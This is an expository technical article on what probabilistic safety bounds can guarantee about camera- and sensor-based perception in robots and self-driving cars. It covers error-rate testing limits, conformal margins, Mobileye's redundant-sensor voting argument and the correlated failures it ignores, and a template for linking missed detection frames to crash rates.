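# What probabilistic safety bounds for vision-based systems can and cannot guarantee about perception

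## How a safety bound is split into parts, and what a measured error rate says

A probabilistic safety bound is an upper limit on the chance that a machine does harm in some unit of use, such as an hour of flight, a kilometre of driving, or one parcel lifted off a belt. Aviation has used such limits for decades, and the usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a far looser limit for robots that handle objects, one failure in ten thousand items. Even at the aviation limit, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

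These limits are harder to meet, and much harder to demonstrate, when a machine steers by camera. A vision model, now nearly always a neural network, turns each camera image into an estimate of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead or the edge of the runway two metres to the left. A planner uses that estimate to choose an action, and motors or brakes carry it out, which changes the next image. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls this a perception–decision–action loop. Many designs put a safety check between the planner and the motors to block any action that the check cannot show to be safe.

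Nobody can drive or fly a billion hours before release, so engineers split the limit into parts small enough to test. A *decomposed safety bound* is an upper limit on the probability of harm, calculated by adding and multiplying component probabilities that are each measured or assumed separately. The final number can be tiny even if one of the components is a very high error rate or a guess.

### Misses, ghosts and false acceptances

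A *miss* is a perception false negative: something dangerous is present and the vision model does not report it. A *ghost* is a perception false positive: the model reports something dangerous that is not there. A miss can kill a pedestrian, while a ghost makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is mostly a nuisance but can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024), a paper on automated driving, also lists errors in an object's type, position or speed. These usually count as misses or ghosts once someone sets a tolerance. For example, labelling a pedestrian as a waste bin is a miss, and for most purposes so is placing a car ten metres too far away.

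The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are easy to confuse when they describe a safety check. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the check is a monitor that raises alarms, so its false positives are needless interventions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) certifies regions of a robot controller's inputs as safe, so its "safety false-positive rate" is the share of the certified region where the controller breaks the safety rules. For Fränzle and Hein, too, a false positive is the dangerous error. The car overtakes because a guard condition was evaluated as true when the road was not clear. The formal definition in their paper mistakenly swaps the two cases. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "false negative" for an overlooked chemical bottle and "false positive"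 for an unsafe task that its household planner fails to catch.

A "false positive rate of 1%" can mean that a safety check blocks 1% of safe actions or that it passes 1% of unsafe ones. The terms *false acceptance* and *false rejection* avoid this ambiguity. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an unsafe action or state, and a false rejection occurs when it blocks a safe one. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same terms, "wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection".

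### Deriving the bound

Take one unit of use, say one encounter with an obstacle. Write $H$ for harm, $E$ for a perception error that matters to the decision, $A$ for the event that the check accepts the planned action, and $U$ for the appearance of a hazard that the analysis did not list. Whenever harm occurs, either $U$ occurred, or $U$ did not occur and perception erred, or $U$ did not occur and perception was right. The probability of the whole cannot exceed the sum over the parts:

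$$P(H) \le P(H, E, \text{no } U) + P(H, \text{no } E, \text{no } U) + P(U)$$

This step does not require independence. If parts overlap, the sum counts some harm twice, so the bound errs on the safe side by being too high.

Now suppose that a blocked action does no harm. Harm after a perception error then requires that the check accepted the action, so the term containing $E$ is at most $P(E \text{ and } A)$. By the definition of conditional probability this equals $P(E) \times P(A \mid E)$. Dropping "no $U$" from the middle term can only enlarge it, which leaves the general form:

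$$P(H) \le P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(H \text{ and no } E) + P(U)$$

The safety bound is the sum of three terms. The first is the rate of perception errors multiplied by the share of those errors that the check accepts. The second covers harm that happens even though perception was right, such as harm from a planner's mistake or worn brakes. The third is a residual for unlisted hazards.

The assumption that a blocked action causes no harm does not always hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe in every situation. For example, stopping abruptly is a poor choice for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. In such cases, the bound needs another term for harm after a rejection.

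The multiplication is also exact, provided that $P(A \mid E)$ is the false acceptance rate among cases in which the vision model has erred. To measure that rate, a team has to run the check on the vision model's own errors. Substituting a rate from elsewhere, such as a benchmark of unsafe actions under good light, assumes independence, meaning that the check does no worse than usual when the vision model fails. Suppose the model errs in 2% of encounters and the check accepts 5% of unsafe actions on the benchmark. The product is 0.001. If most of the errors happen in fog, and the check (perhaps another network working from the same image) accepts 60% of them there, the true figure is nearer 0.012.

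In a discussion of pairs of computer programs, Littlewood and Strigini explained why this should be expected. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

The word "residual" has three meanings here. He et al. use "residual risk" for the whole failure rate of a system. Guerin et al. use "residual hazard" for the danger that remains after monitoring, which corresponds to the product $P(E)\,P(A \mid E)$. The residual term $P(U)$ covers hazards that nobody listed. A team can in principle measure the product, but it mostly cannot measure $P(U)$, because it would have listed any hazard it knew to count.

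### The same product from very different eyes

A safety bound alone doesn't show how accurate the vision model is, because a check that catches more errors can offset a less accurate model. Suppose one robot's vision model errs in 2% of encounters and its check accepts 5% of those errors. The bound is $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$. A second robot has the same bound if its vision model errs in half of encounters and its check accepts one error in 500, since $0.5 \times 0.002 = 0.001$.

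The check on the robot with poor vision has to block almost half of all encounters, so that robot gets little done. Its safety also depends far more on the check staying reliable. If a new building or a dirty lens raises the false acceptance rate to 10% on both robots, the overall rate rises from 0.001 to 0.002 for the robot with good vision and to 0.05 for the other.

Real checks often miss far more than 5% of errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network erred on 20.2% of images. Two monitors together cut this by about 7.5 percentage points, to 12.7%, so they accepted roughly 63% of the errors. This calculation uses definitions from Guerin and colleagues, in which the hazard a monitor removes and the hazard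 that remains add up to the hazard of the vision model alone. Guerin and colleagues warn that such figures hold only for the model and operating domain tested. A monitor that works well with one detector may work badly with another.

A bound can also be silent about perception altogether. Corsi and colleagues split a robot's controller into a large network that reads images and instructions, and a small one that picks the action from a few simple sensor readings plus a summary from the large network. In their indoor test those readings came from lidar, a laser rangefinder, along 11 rays. They verify the small network for every summary that the large one could possibly send, so a hallucination about the camera image cannot break the guarantee. With a stated confidence, the rate of safety violations is at most

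$$\rho \times \bar{d} \times \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the volume of the certified region as a share of all possible inputs, $\rho$ is the largest share of that region that may be falsely certified, and $\bar{d}$ is the greatest density with which the robot's time piles up at any one input. The product $\rho\mu$ caps the volume of bad inputs that the verifier passed, and $\bar{d}$ caps how much time the robot can spend among them. The derivation is neat and needs no independence, but it takes the lidar readings as given. If the laser passes through a glass door, the formula has no term for it.

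A decision can sometimes be more reliable than the perception behind it, as Fränzle and Hein argue. In their example, a car needs to swerve if any of ten grid cells ahead contains an obstacle. The car doesn't have to recognise the whole obstacle or name it correctly, because detecting one occupied cell is enough. They cite object detection rates below two thirds in poor visibility, but still find it plausible that a well-phrased condition improves reliability by orders of magnitude. The gain depends on how correlated the errors are. If three occupied cells are each missed 10% of the time and the misses are independent, all three are missed in one case in a thousand, but if the same patch of glare hides all three, they are all missed in one case in ten.

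### What a test of *n* images establishes

So far the rates have been simple numbers. In practice each comes from a test of limited size. Suppose that the vision model errs on each image with the same probability $p$ and that the images are independent trials. The number of errors $S$ in $n$ images then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(S = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The exact binomial interval turns an observed error count into limits on $p$, and only the upper limit matters for safety. After $k$ errors in $n$ images, the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is 5%. At any larger $p$, that probability is lower.

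If a system's error rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ test images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly $-3$. A claim of at most one error in a thousand images therefore requires about 3,000 test images with no errors, and a claim of at most one in a million requires about three million.

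The upper limits matter more when rates are multiplied. Say a team tests 1,000 images, the vision model errs on 20, and the check accepts one of the 20. These are the rates of the robot with good vision above, and their product is again 0.001. But the upper limit on 20 errors in 1,000 is about 0.029, and on one acceptance in 20 it is about 0.22. The product of these limits is 0.006, six times the estimate of 0.001, and the confidence drops to 90% because either limit may be too low. If the team had instead counted accepted errors directly, one in 1,000, the upper limit would have been 0.0047 at 95% confidence. Splitting the bound therefore makes it worse on a single data set. Splitting helps when engineers can run the check on many more errors than the test produced, for example by injecting errors on purpose, though they then have to assume that injected errors resemble natural ones.

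All of this assumes independent trials, but video frames are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. If the vision model handles all of them correctly, the $3/n$ rule appears to give an error rate below 0.00003. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a model that detects or misses a cyclist in one frame will probably do the same in the next. If the hour contained 60 distinct encounters, the cautious limit counts each encounter as one trial and is $3/60$, or 5%.

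As a rough correction for such clusters, $n$ frames carry about as much information as $n / (1 + (m-1)r)$ independent ones, where $m$ is the number of frames per encounter and $r$ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. With $r = 0.5$, the 108,000 frames carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. A related mistake is to shuffle the frames of one video and then split them between training and testing, which tests the model on near-copies of its training data.

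Wrong labels also limit how low an error rate a test can establish. A test compares the vision model's output with what a human annotator or another sensor recorded as the truth. When the model is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too. The true error rate is therefore at most the rate of disagreement plus the rate of wrong labels. This holds even if model errors and label errors are not independent, and more data does not remove the label term. If one label in 200 is wrong, this bound cannot fall below 0.005, even if the model agrees with the labels on all of ten million images. The model and the annotator are also likely to make the same mistakes, such as overlooking a dim figure at the edge of the headlights, and the test then records a success.

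### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what these limits mean for aircraft computers. A failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing until the first expected failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. If the software reads its inputs ten times a second, the same requirement allows a failure probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input.

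Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it on evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is $t_0/(t + t_0)$. The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again as it already has, so an observer needs to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Prior knowledge helps only if it is strong. An observer who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that before the test begins.

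A bound of $10^{-9}$ can be split into two parts, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, that are demanding but possible to test, but multiplying the two measured rates gives the joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examined an earlier version of this idea, in which three separately written programs vote on the answer. If each program fails once in a million executions, and independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, the probability of such a joint failure within an hour is about $10^{-8}$. Without independence, the same measurements show only that this probability lies between zero and about one in a hundred.

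A test of reasonable length cannot establish independence either. Suppose each program fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and the rate of joint failure is really $10^{-7}$ per hour, a thousand times what independence predicts. A 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures and so would seem to confirm independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption at failure rates high enough to observe. They had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. Joint failures were so frequent that they rejected independence at the 99% level.

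Butler and Finelli saw two options, to accept only the reliability that tests can demonstrate or to give up on measuring reliability experimentally, and called neither "very appealing". The position has changed little in principle. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the committee behind IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, had also accepted by 2010 that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. He et al. are more hopeful. They want to use statistical sampling, much of it in simulation, to prove that a system's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. But they also warn that differences between the simulator and the real world can make the risk look smaller than it is. Where testing falls short, a reliability claim has to rest on some assumption, and it matters whether anyone has stated that assumption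 and checked it where possible.

### Margins from conformal prediction

Engineers often want a margin rather than an error rate: how far off might this distance estimate be? *Split conformal prediction* answers that with very few assumptions about the vision model, which can be an arbitrary black box. The recipe needs a *calibration set*, $n$ labelled examples kept apart from training. For each example one computes a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the error in metres. To allow a failure probability of $\alpha$, one sorts the scores and takes the one at position

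$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score $\hat q$. For a new example, the probability that its score is at most $\hat q$ is at least $1 - \alpha$.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres and a planner keeps an extra 0.8 metres of distance, that margin will cover the error in a new image with at least 90% probability.

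The method assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so it falls among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1 - \alpha$. Ties can only raise this probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive frames of one drive generally are not, and neither are calibration images taken in summer and new images taken in winter. When the data behind a rate differ from the conditions of use, which is called a *distribution shift*, the guarantee no longer applies unless a further argument covers the difference. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted, before this work on neural networks, that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment,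 and that nobody knew how to carry a figure from one environment to another.

Guaranteeing a small failure probability takes many examples here, as it did with the binomial limit. The position $k$ cannot exceed $n$, so $n$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is nine examples for a 90% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%.

The guarantee is also *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over all situations in the distribution and over the random draw of the calibration set. Suppose one image in ten is foggy. A 90% guarantee can then hold even if the margin suffices in 98% of clear images but only 18% of foggy ones, since $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.9$. A *conditional guarantee* holds within a named condition, such as fog or a distance under 30 metres. Calibrating separately on foggy images, if there are enough of them, gives a guarantee for fog, but it is still an average over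 all kinds of fog. A plain error rate of 2% is likewise an average over the test set, and a car that enters a fog bank may face a much higher rate for as long as it stays there.

### Measured, assumed, left out

A single bound may therefore combine an error rate from a few thousand images, a false acceptance rate from a few dozen errors, an independence assumption and a residual term that someone set to zero without saying so. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, treat any claim asserted without justification as an assumption, whatever the document calls it, which is a useful rule for examining such a bound. They also count hazards that the argument never addressed among the ordinary reasons to doubt it.

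Their rule suggests asking what the team behind any decomposed bound measured, on which data, and over how many independent trials. It also suggests asking what the team assumed, especially wherever it multiplied terms, and what it left out.

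## Three independent sensing systems in a self-driving car

Butler and Finelli showed that no test of reasonable length can establish that separately built systems fail independently. One of the best-known safety arguments for self-driving cars nevertheless relies on a version of that assumption. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed letting three sensing systems vote to reach an extremely low rate of perception errors in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes camera-based driving systems, but their design also uses radar and lidar, so the camera contributes only one factor in the bound.

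Most of their paper concerns planning. It sets out driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that cover situations such as following another car and responding to one that cuts in. They prove that a car that obeys the rules and perceives its surroundings correctly will never be to blame for a crash. A car designed to follow the rules could therefore be to blame only because of a hardware fault, a software bug or a perception error.

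Human driving causes about one fatality per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, so their target is $10^{-9}$ fatalities per hour, a figure they take partly from aviation. Their calculation allocates the whole allowance to perception errors. The average American drives a little under 300 hours a year, so testing this directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

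### A two-out-of-three vote

Engineers build the three subsystems separately, each on a different technology. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. A miss or a ghost counts as safety-critical only if it makes a subsystem misclassify the situation.

Full independence would be a lot to ask, so the argument uses a weaker condition. Two errors $A$ and $B$ are *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

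$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le c\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With $c = 1$, joint failures are no more common than they would be if the systems failed independently, while with $c = 50$ they may be up to fifty times as common. The condition sets only an upper limit because joint failures that are rarer than expected do no harm.

Suppose that each subsystem has a miss in a given hour with probability at most $p$. The majority can miss a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, and for each pair the probability of a joint miss is at most $cp^2$, so

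$$P(\text{majority misses}) \le 3cp^2$$

If all three subsystems miss, the sum counts that case three times, which only makes the bound more cautious. The same steps give $3cp^2$ for ghosts, and adding the two gives

$$P(\text{safety-critical error}) \le 6cp^2$$

With $c = 1$, the target of $10^{-9}$ requires a $p$ of about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure of each kind in 77,000 hours. By the $3/n$ rule, about 230,000 failure-free hours per subsystem would demonstrate this at 95% confidence. About 770 average drivers together drive that many hours in a year. In this sense, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that something like $10^5$ examples can replace $10^9$. The three subsystems can share the same recorded drives. Being 95% confident in all six rates at once takes about 370,000 hours, which is still on the order of $10^5$.

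The test also requires labels for what was actually on the road during those hours. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, estimate that labelling one image by hand costs at least €0.78. At one labelled image per second, 230,000 hours would cost around €640 million, and $10^9$ hours almost €3 trillion. If $c$ is near 1, the vote therefore makes an otherwise impossible test feasible, though still expensive.

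### Nobody can measure *c* cheaply

If two events each have probability $p$, the probability that both happen is at most $p$, so $c$ never needs to exceed $1/p$, which is about 77,000 here. At that extreme, the subsystems all fail in the same hours, and the vote fails as often as any one of them. Between the extremes, the required test time grows with the square root of $c$. If $c$ is 100, each subsystem needs 2.3 million failure-free hours, and if $c$ is 10,000, each needs 23 million.

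The test drives provide almost no information about $c$. A team that has driven its 230,000 hours without any failure has also seen no joint failure. The $3/n$ rule then caps the joint failure rate at $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, the same as for each subsystem alone, so the data still allow a $c$ of 77,000. If $c$ is really 1, a given pair of subsystems fails together about once in six billion hours, and it takes billions of hours to rule out a much higher rate. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same result for the correlation between errors. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

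So any value for $c$ has to come from an argument about causes. Suppose that two subsystems fail independently in any given conditions, but with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ that change with the conditions. Averaging over all conditions gives

$$c = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q_1, q_2)}{p_1 p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive when the same conditions are hard for both subsystems, which is Littlewood and Strigini's point about hard inputs. It is negative when each subsystem is strong where the other is weak. If both fail only in heavy fog and one hour in 100 is foggy, then $c$ is 100, even though the failures are independent within the fog.

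Danger is also a common cause of failures, because a subsystem can only miss a danger that exists. If an overturned lorry blocks the road in one hour of driving out of 1,000, and each subsystem independently misses one such lorry in 100, then each has a miss rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, well within the limit. But any two of them miss the same lorry at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, a thousand times $p^2$. So even subsystems that miss dangers independently can have a large $c$ if the team counts failures per hour of driving. Counting failures per dangerous encounter removes this effect, but a team collects dangerous encounters far more slowly than hours of driving.

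### Opposite errors in fog

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors that $c$ is low. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera struggles in bad weather but rarely has trouble with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because its light bounces off particles in the air. The bound treats misses and ghosts separately, so a camera miss and a lidar ghost do not count as a joint failure.

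This is reasonable as a description of typical errors, but the bound depends on rare ones. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system for "eyes-off" driving in motorway traffic jams. It lists precipitation among the factors that may shorten a sensor's detection distance, because water droplets damp the signal. A lidar can therefore miss a distant car in the same fog that hides it from the camera. The radar may still detect the car, but the other two sensors outvote it.

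The other part of the defence is slowing down. In heavy fog, a lidar that reports danger all around makes the planner drive very cautiously, and at low speed an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm. It's not obvious how this fits with the vote, because a lidar that alone reports danger should be outvoted two to one. Perhaps the design lets a single subsystem reduce the speed anyway. That would help with errors that come with a warning, but not when two subsystems wrongly report a clear road.

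### Evidence on correlated errors

The more familiar correlation coefficient $\rho$ can be converted to $c$. Gottschalk and colleagues show that two subsystems with the same small error rate $p$ fail together with probability of about $\rho p + p^2$, so $c$ is about $1 + \rho/p$. At $p = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, even a correlation of 0.01 gives a $c$ of nearly 800. Testing the voting system would then take around 180 million failure-free hours per subsystem. At a correlation of 0.15 it would take 2.7 billion, close to the three billion needed to test the whole car directly.

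To measure how correlated neural networks' errors are in practice, they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Adding a penalty for shared errors during training reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

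Another experiment imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24. A vote that needed three correct networks out of five succeeded on 82% of digits, compared with about 90% if the errors had been independent. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to 0.15, but one of the networks then recognised only 17% of the digits.

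How far this applies to cars is debatable, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that the results do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar. The error rates are also far above $10^{-5}$. The networks that looked from different angles each got about a quarter of the digits wrong, and at that error rate a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a $c$ of only 1.7. If $c$ stayed at 1.7 as the networks improved, each subsystem would need about 300,000 test hours and the 2017 argument would still hold. If the correlation stayed at 0.24, $c$ would rise to almost 19,000 and the vote would be close to useless. We can't tell from the experiments which would happen. There is some reason to fear the second, since engineers fix the easy errors first and the hard situations that remain may be hard for every sensor.

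Werling and colleagues use almost the same vote as Mobileye. Their car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes when two of the three detect a pedestrian. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each miss rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ is the number of misses in $n$ encounters, to allow for the small sample. If the misses are independent, the vote fails in about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ of encounters, and the test needs a hundredth of the data that a test of the whole system would. If two of the sensors had missed the same pedestrian, however, the vote would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, and the same formula would give a failure rate of 0.002, about 180 times as high.

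They call independence an assumption for a "first analysis" and give a counterexample. Radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at once. In a two-out-of-three vote, they would then overrule a camera that had detected the object correctly. Using different sensor principles and training each channel on its own data can reduce such shared causes but, in their view, cannot eliminate them. Their method therefore estimates error rates separately for each type of scenario, such as one with a stationary obstacle, and models the remaining dependence explicitly. This claims less than a single value of $c$ would, and it requires test-track experiments for scenarios that are rare on the road.

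Faults inside the car can also affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, treats independence as holding reasonably well when low sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring. Independence fails for software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and for calibration faults, which shift measured positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

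### From three subsystems to two channels

Mobileye later built two sensing channels. According to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company ran one fleet of test cars on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, and intended to combine both in the finished car. Shashua compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. The comparison is good, but two different phones can still fail together from a shared cause, such as losing signal in a tunnel.

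Two channels have no majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports danger, a miss requires both to fail and has a probability of at most $cp^2$. But a ghost in either channel also makes the car brake, so the ghost rate can be as high as $2p$. The 2017 paper counted ghosts as dangerous, but Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, sets them aside because needless braking will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time.

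Weast multiplies $10^4$ hours between failures for one channel by $10^4$ for the other and gets $10^8$ hours for the pair. But that product is in square hours, because the calculation leaves out how long a failure lasts. If each channel fails independently once in $T$ hours and stays faulty for $D$ hours, both are faulty together about once in $T^2/2D$ hours. With $T = 10^4$, that is $10^8$ hours if failures last half an hour and three billion hours if they last a minute. If a camera stays misaligned for 100 hours before anyone notices, and faults in the other channel last as long, the result is 500,000 hours.

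Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a page still online in August 2026, repeats the claim that separate channels need tens of thousands of hours of validation, while a system that fuses all its sensors first needs hundreds of millions. It gives no data on joint failures. According to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*, the company's planned robotaxi service also uses independent sensing systems that check one another.

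The company has also extended the vote to questions with more than two answers. Three systems may propose three different positions for a lane, and then no majority exists. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides, give the systems different roles instead. A *primary* system predicts the lane, a *guardian* checks the prediction, and a *fallback* takes over if the guardian rejects it. The result can be wrong in three ways:

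- The primary is wrong and the guardian falsely accepts its prediction.
- The primary is right, but the guardian falsely rejects it and the fallback is wrong.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.

Each way the combined system can fail requires two failures, so the bound is again $3cp^2$. This assumes that the failures are independent, as the slides state. At their example rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, the combined system would fail about once in 330,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion.

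The target has also become looser. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, ask for a time between failures at least as good as human statistics, and add a separate duty to eliminate unreasonable risk. If the human figure is one fatality in a million hours and $c$ is 1, the failure-free hours required for the vote fall to only about 7,300 per subsystem. A direct test would take three million hours, which 10,000 cars could drive in a year, so a company could check for joint failures by counting them, though mostly after its cars were on sale. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, estimate that matching an average German driver requires fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours, and they consider it impractical to demonstrate safety by test driving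 alone before mass deployment.

### A camera without a second technology

A car that perceives only through cameras has no other kind of sensor whose error rate can be multiplied with that of the cameras. Three networks can still vote on the same images, and the $6cp^2$ bound applies to them as it does to any three subsystems with a suitable $c$, but $c$ is likely to be very large. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, a second network given the same images also failed on roughly 60 to 80% of those that the first got wrong. Errors should be somewhat less correlated across cameras with overlapping views, as they were for digits seen from several angles, but darkness and fog affect all the cameras. Gottschalk and colleagues expect redundancy to cut the necessary data by at most a factor of ten, even with the lowest correlation they measured.

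A camera-only system therefore cannot use the shortcut from $10^9$ hours to $10^5$. On Weast's figures, its single channel would have to reach $10^8$ hours between failures, or about 137,000 years at two hours of driving a day. A camera-only car might be that reliable, but its maker could not use this argument to demonstrate it more quickly.

The argument also doesn't establish how good Mobileye's own cameras are. The rate of $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ is a requirement derived from the target, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report no measurement of it. The company's slides compare Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye in a table that has a column for mean time between failures but no figures in it. The three subsystems don't have to be equally good under the formula. If $c$ is 1, the system still meets the target with a camera that fails ten times as often as the requirement allows, once in 7,700 hours,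 as long as radar and lidar each fail only about once in 520,000 hours.

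## From missed frames to crashes: a stopped car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked out how reliable each sensing system would have to be, without measuring one. A team with a finished detector can measure how often it misses a car in a single frame, but needs to know how often the vehicle will crash. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) proposed a template for calculating the crash rate from the detector's errors and filled it in for one situation, a self-driving car approaching a stopped car. Their example uses PointPillars, a detector that reads lidar scans rather than camera images, but they designed the template for any perception component, and a later paper applied it to a camera.

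Earlier safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) mostly left out this calculation. Salay and colleagues give the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues as an example. The templates include a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but they don't show how missed traffic lights affect the crash rate.

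### From a crash down to a single frame

The template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), starts from the probability that the car crashes in a randomly chosen frame because of a perception error. A frame is one sensor reading and the detector's output for it, and the example uses ten frames per second. The argument assumes that everything else in the car, such as the brakes, works as designed.

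Salay and colleagues divide these crashes by hazard. A *hazardous misperception pattern* pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, the car is waiting to turn left, and for several frames the detector fails to report an oncoming car. If the patterns don't overlap, their probabilities simply add up:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le R + \sum_i h_i\, m_i\, c_i$$

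For each pattern $i$, the exposure $h_i$ is the probability that a given frame completes an instance of the situation, $m_i$ is the probability that the hazardous errors occur during such an instance, and $c_i$ is the probability of a crash when they do. The residual term $R$ covers hazards that nobody listed.

Only $m_i$ depends much on the detector. It also depends on conditions such as rain, low light or the colour of the other car, which make perception harder without changing how the car ought to drive. ISCaP therefore splits $m_i$ by condition:

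$$m_i = \sum_j q_{ij}\, m_{ij}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the share of instances in which condition $j$ holds, and $m_{ij}$ is the probability of the hazardous errors under that condition. A team can then see which conditions contribute most to the risk.

The remaining step is from sequences to frames. A test data set gives an error rate per frame, but a crash takes many errors during one approach, so each condition needs a formula that links the two. Nearly everything in the example depends on this formula.

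### Fourteen misses in 55 frames

The car in the example drives at up to 40 km/h. It starts to brake gently about 35 metres before the stopped car and comes to rest four metres behind it 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, later. If the detector stops reporting the car ahead, the driving software may treat the road as clear and accelerate.

Salay and colleagues used simple physics and a simulator to find the shortest interruption of braking that could cause a crash. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the approaching car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the car accelerates fully during the interruption, it reaches 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left, which is almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop.

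At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. A single miss does not interrupt the braking, because a *tracker* remembers objects from earlier frames and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames. (This presupposes that the tracker already follows the stopped car. If the detector has never reported it, the car has no track to keep alive, and at 40 km/h it is too late to stop after about 12 frames.)

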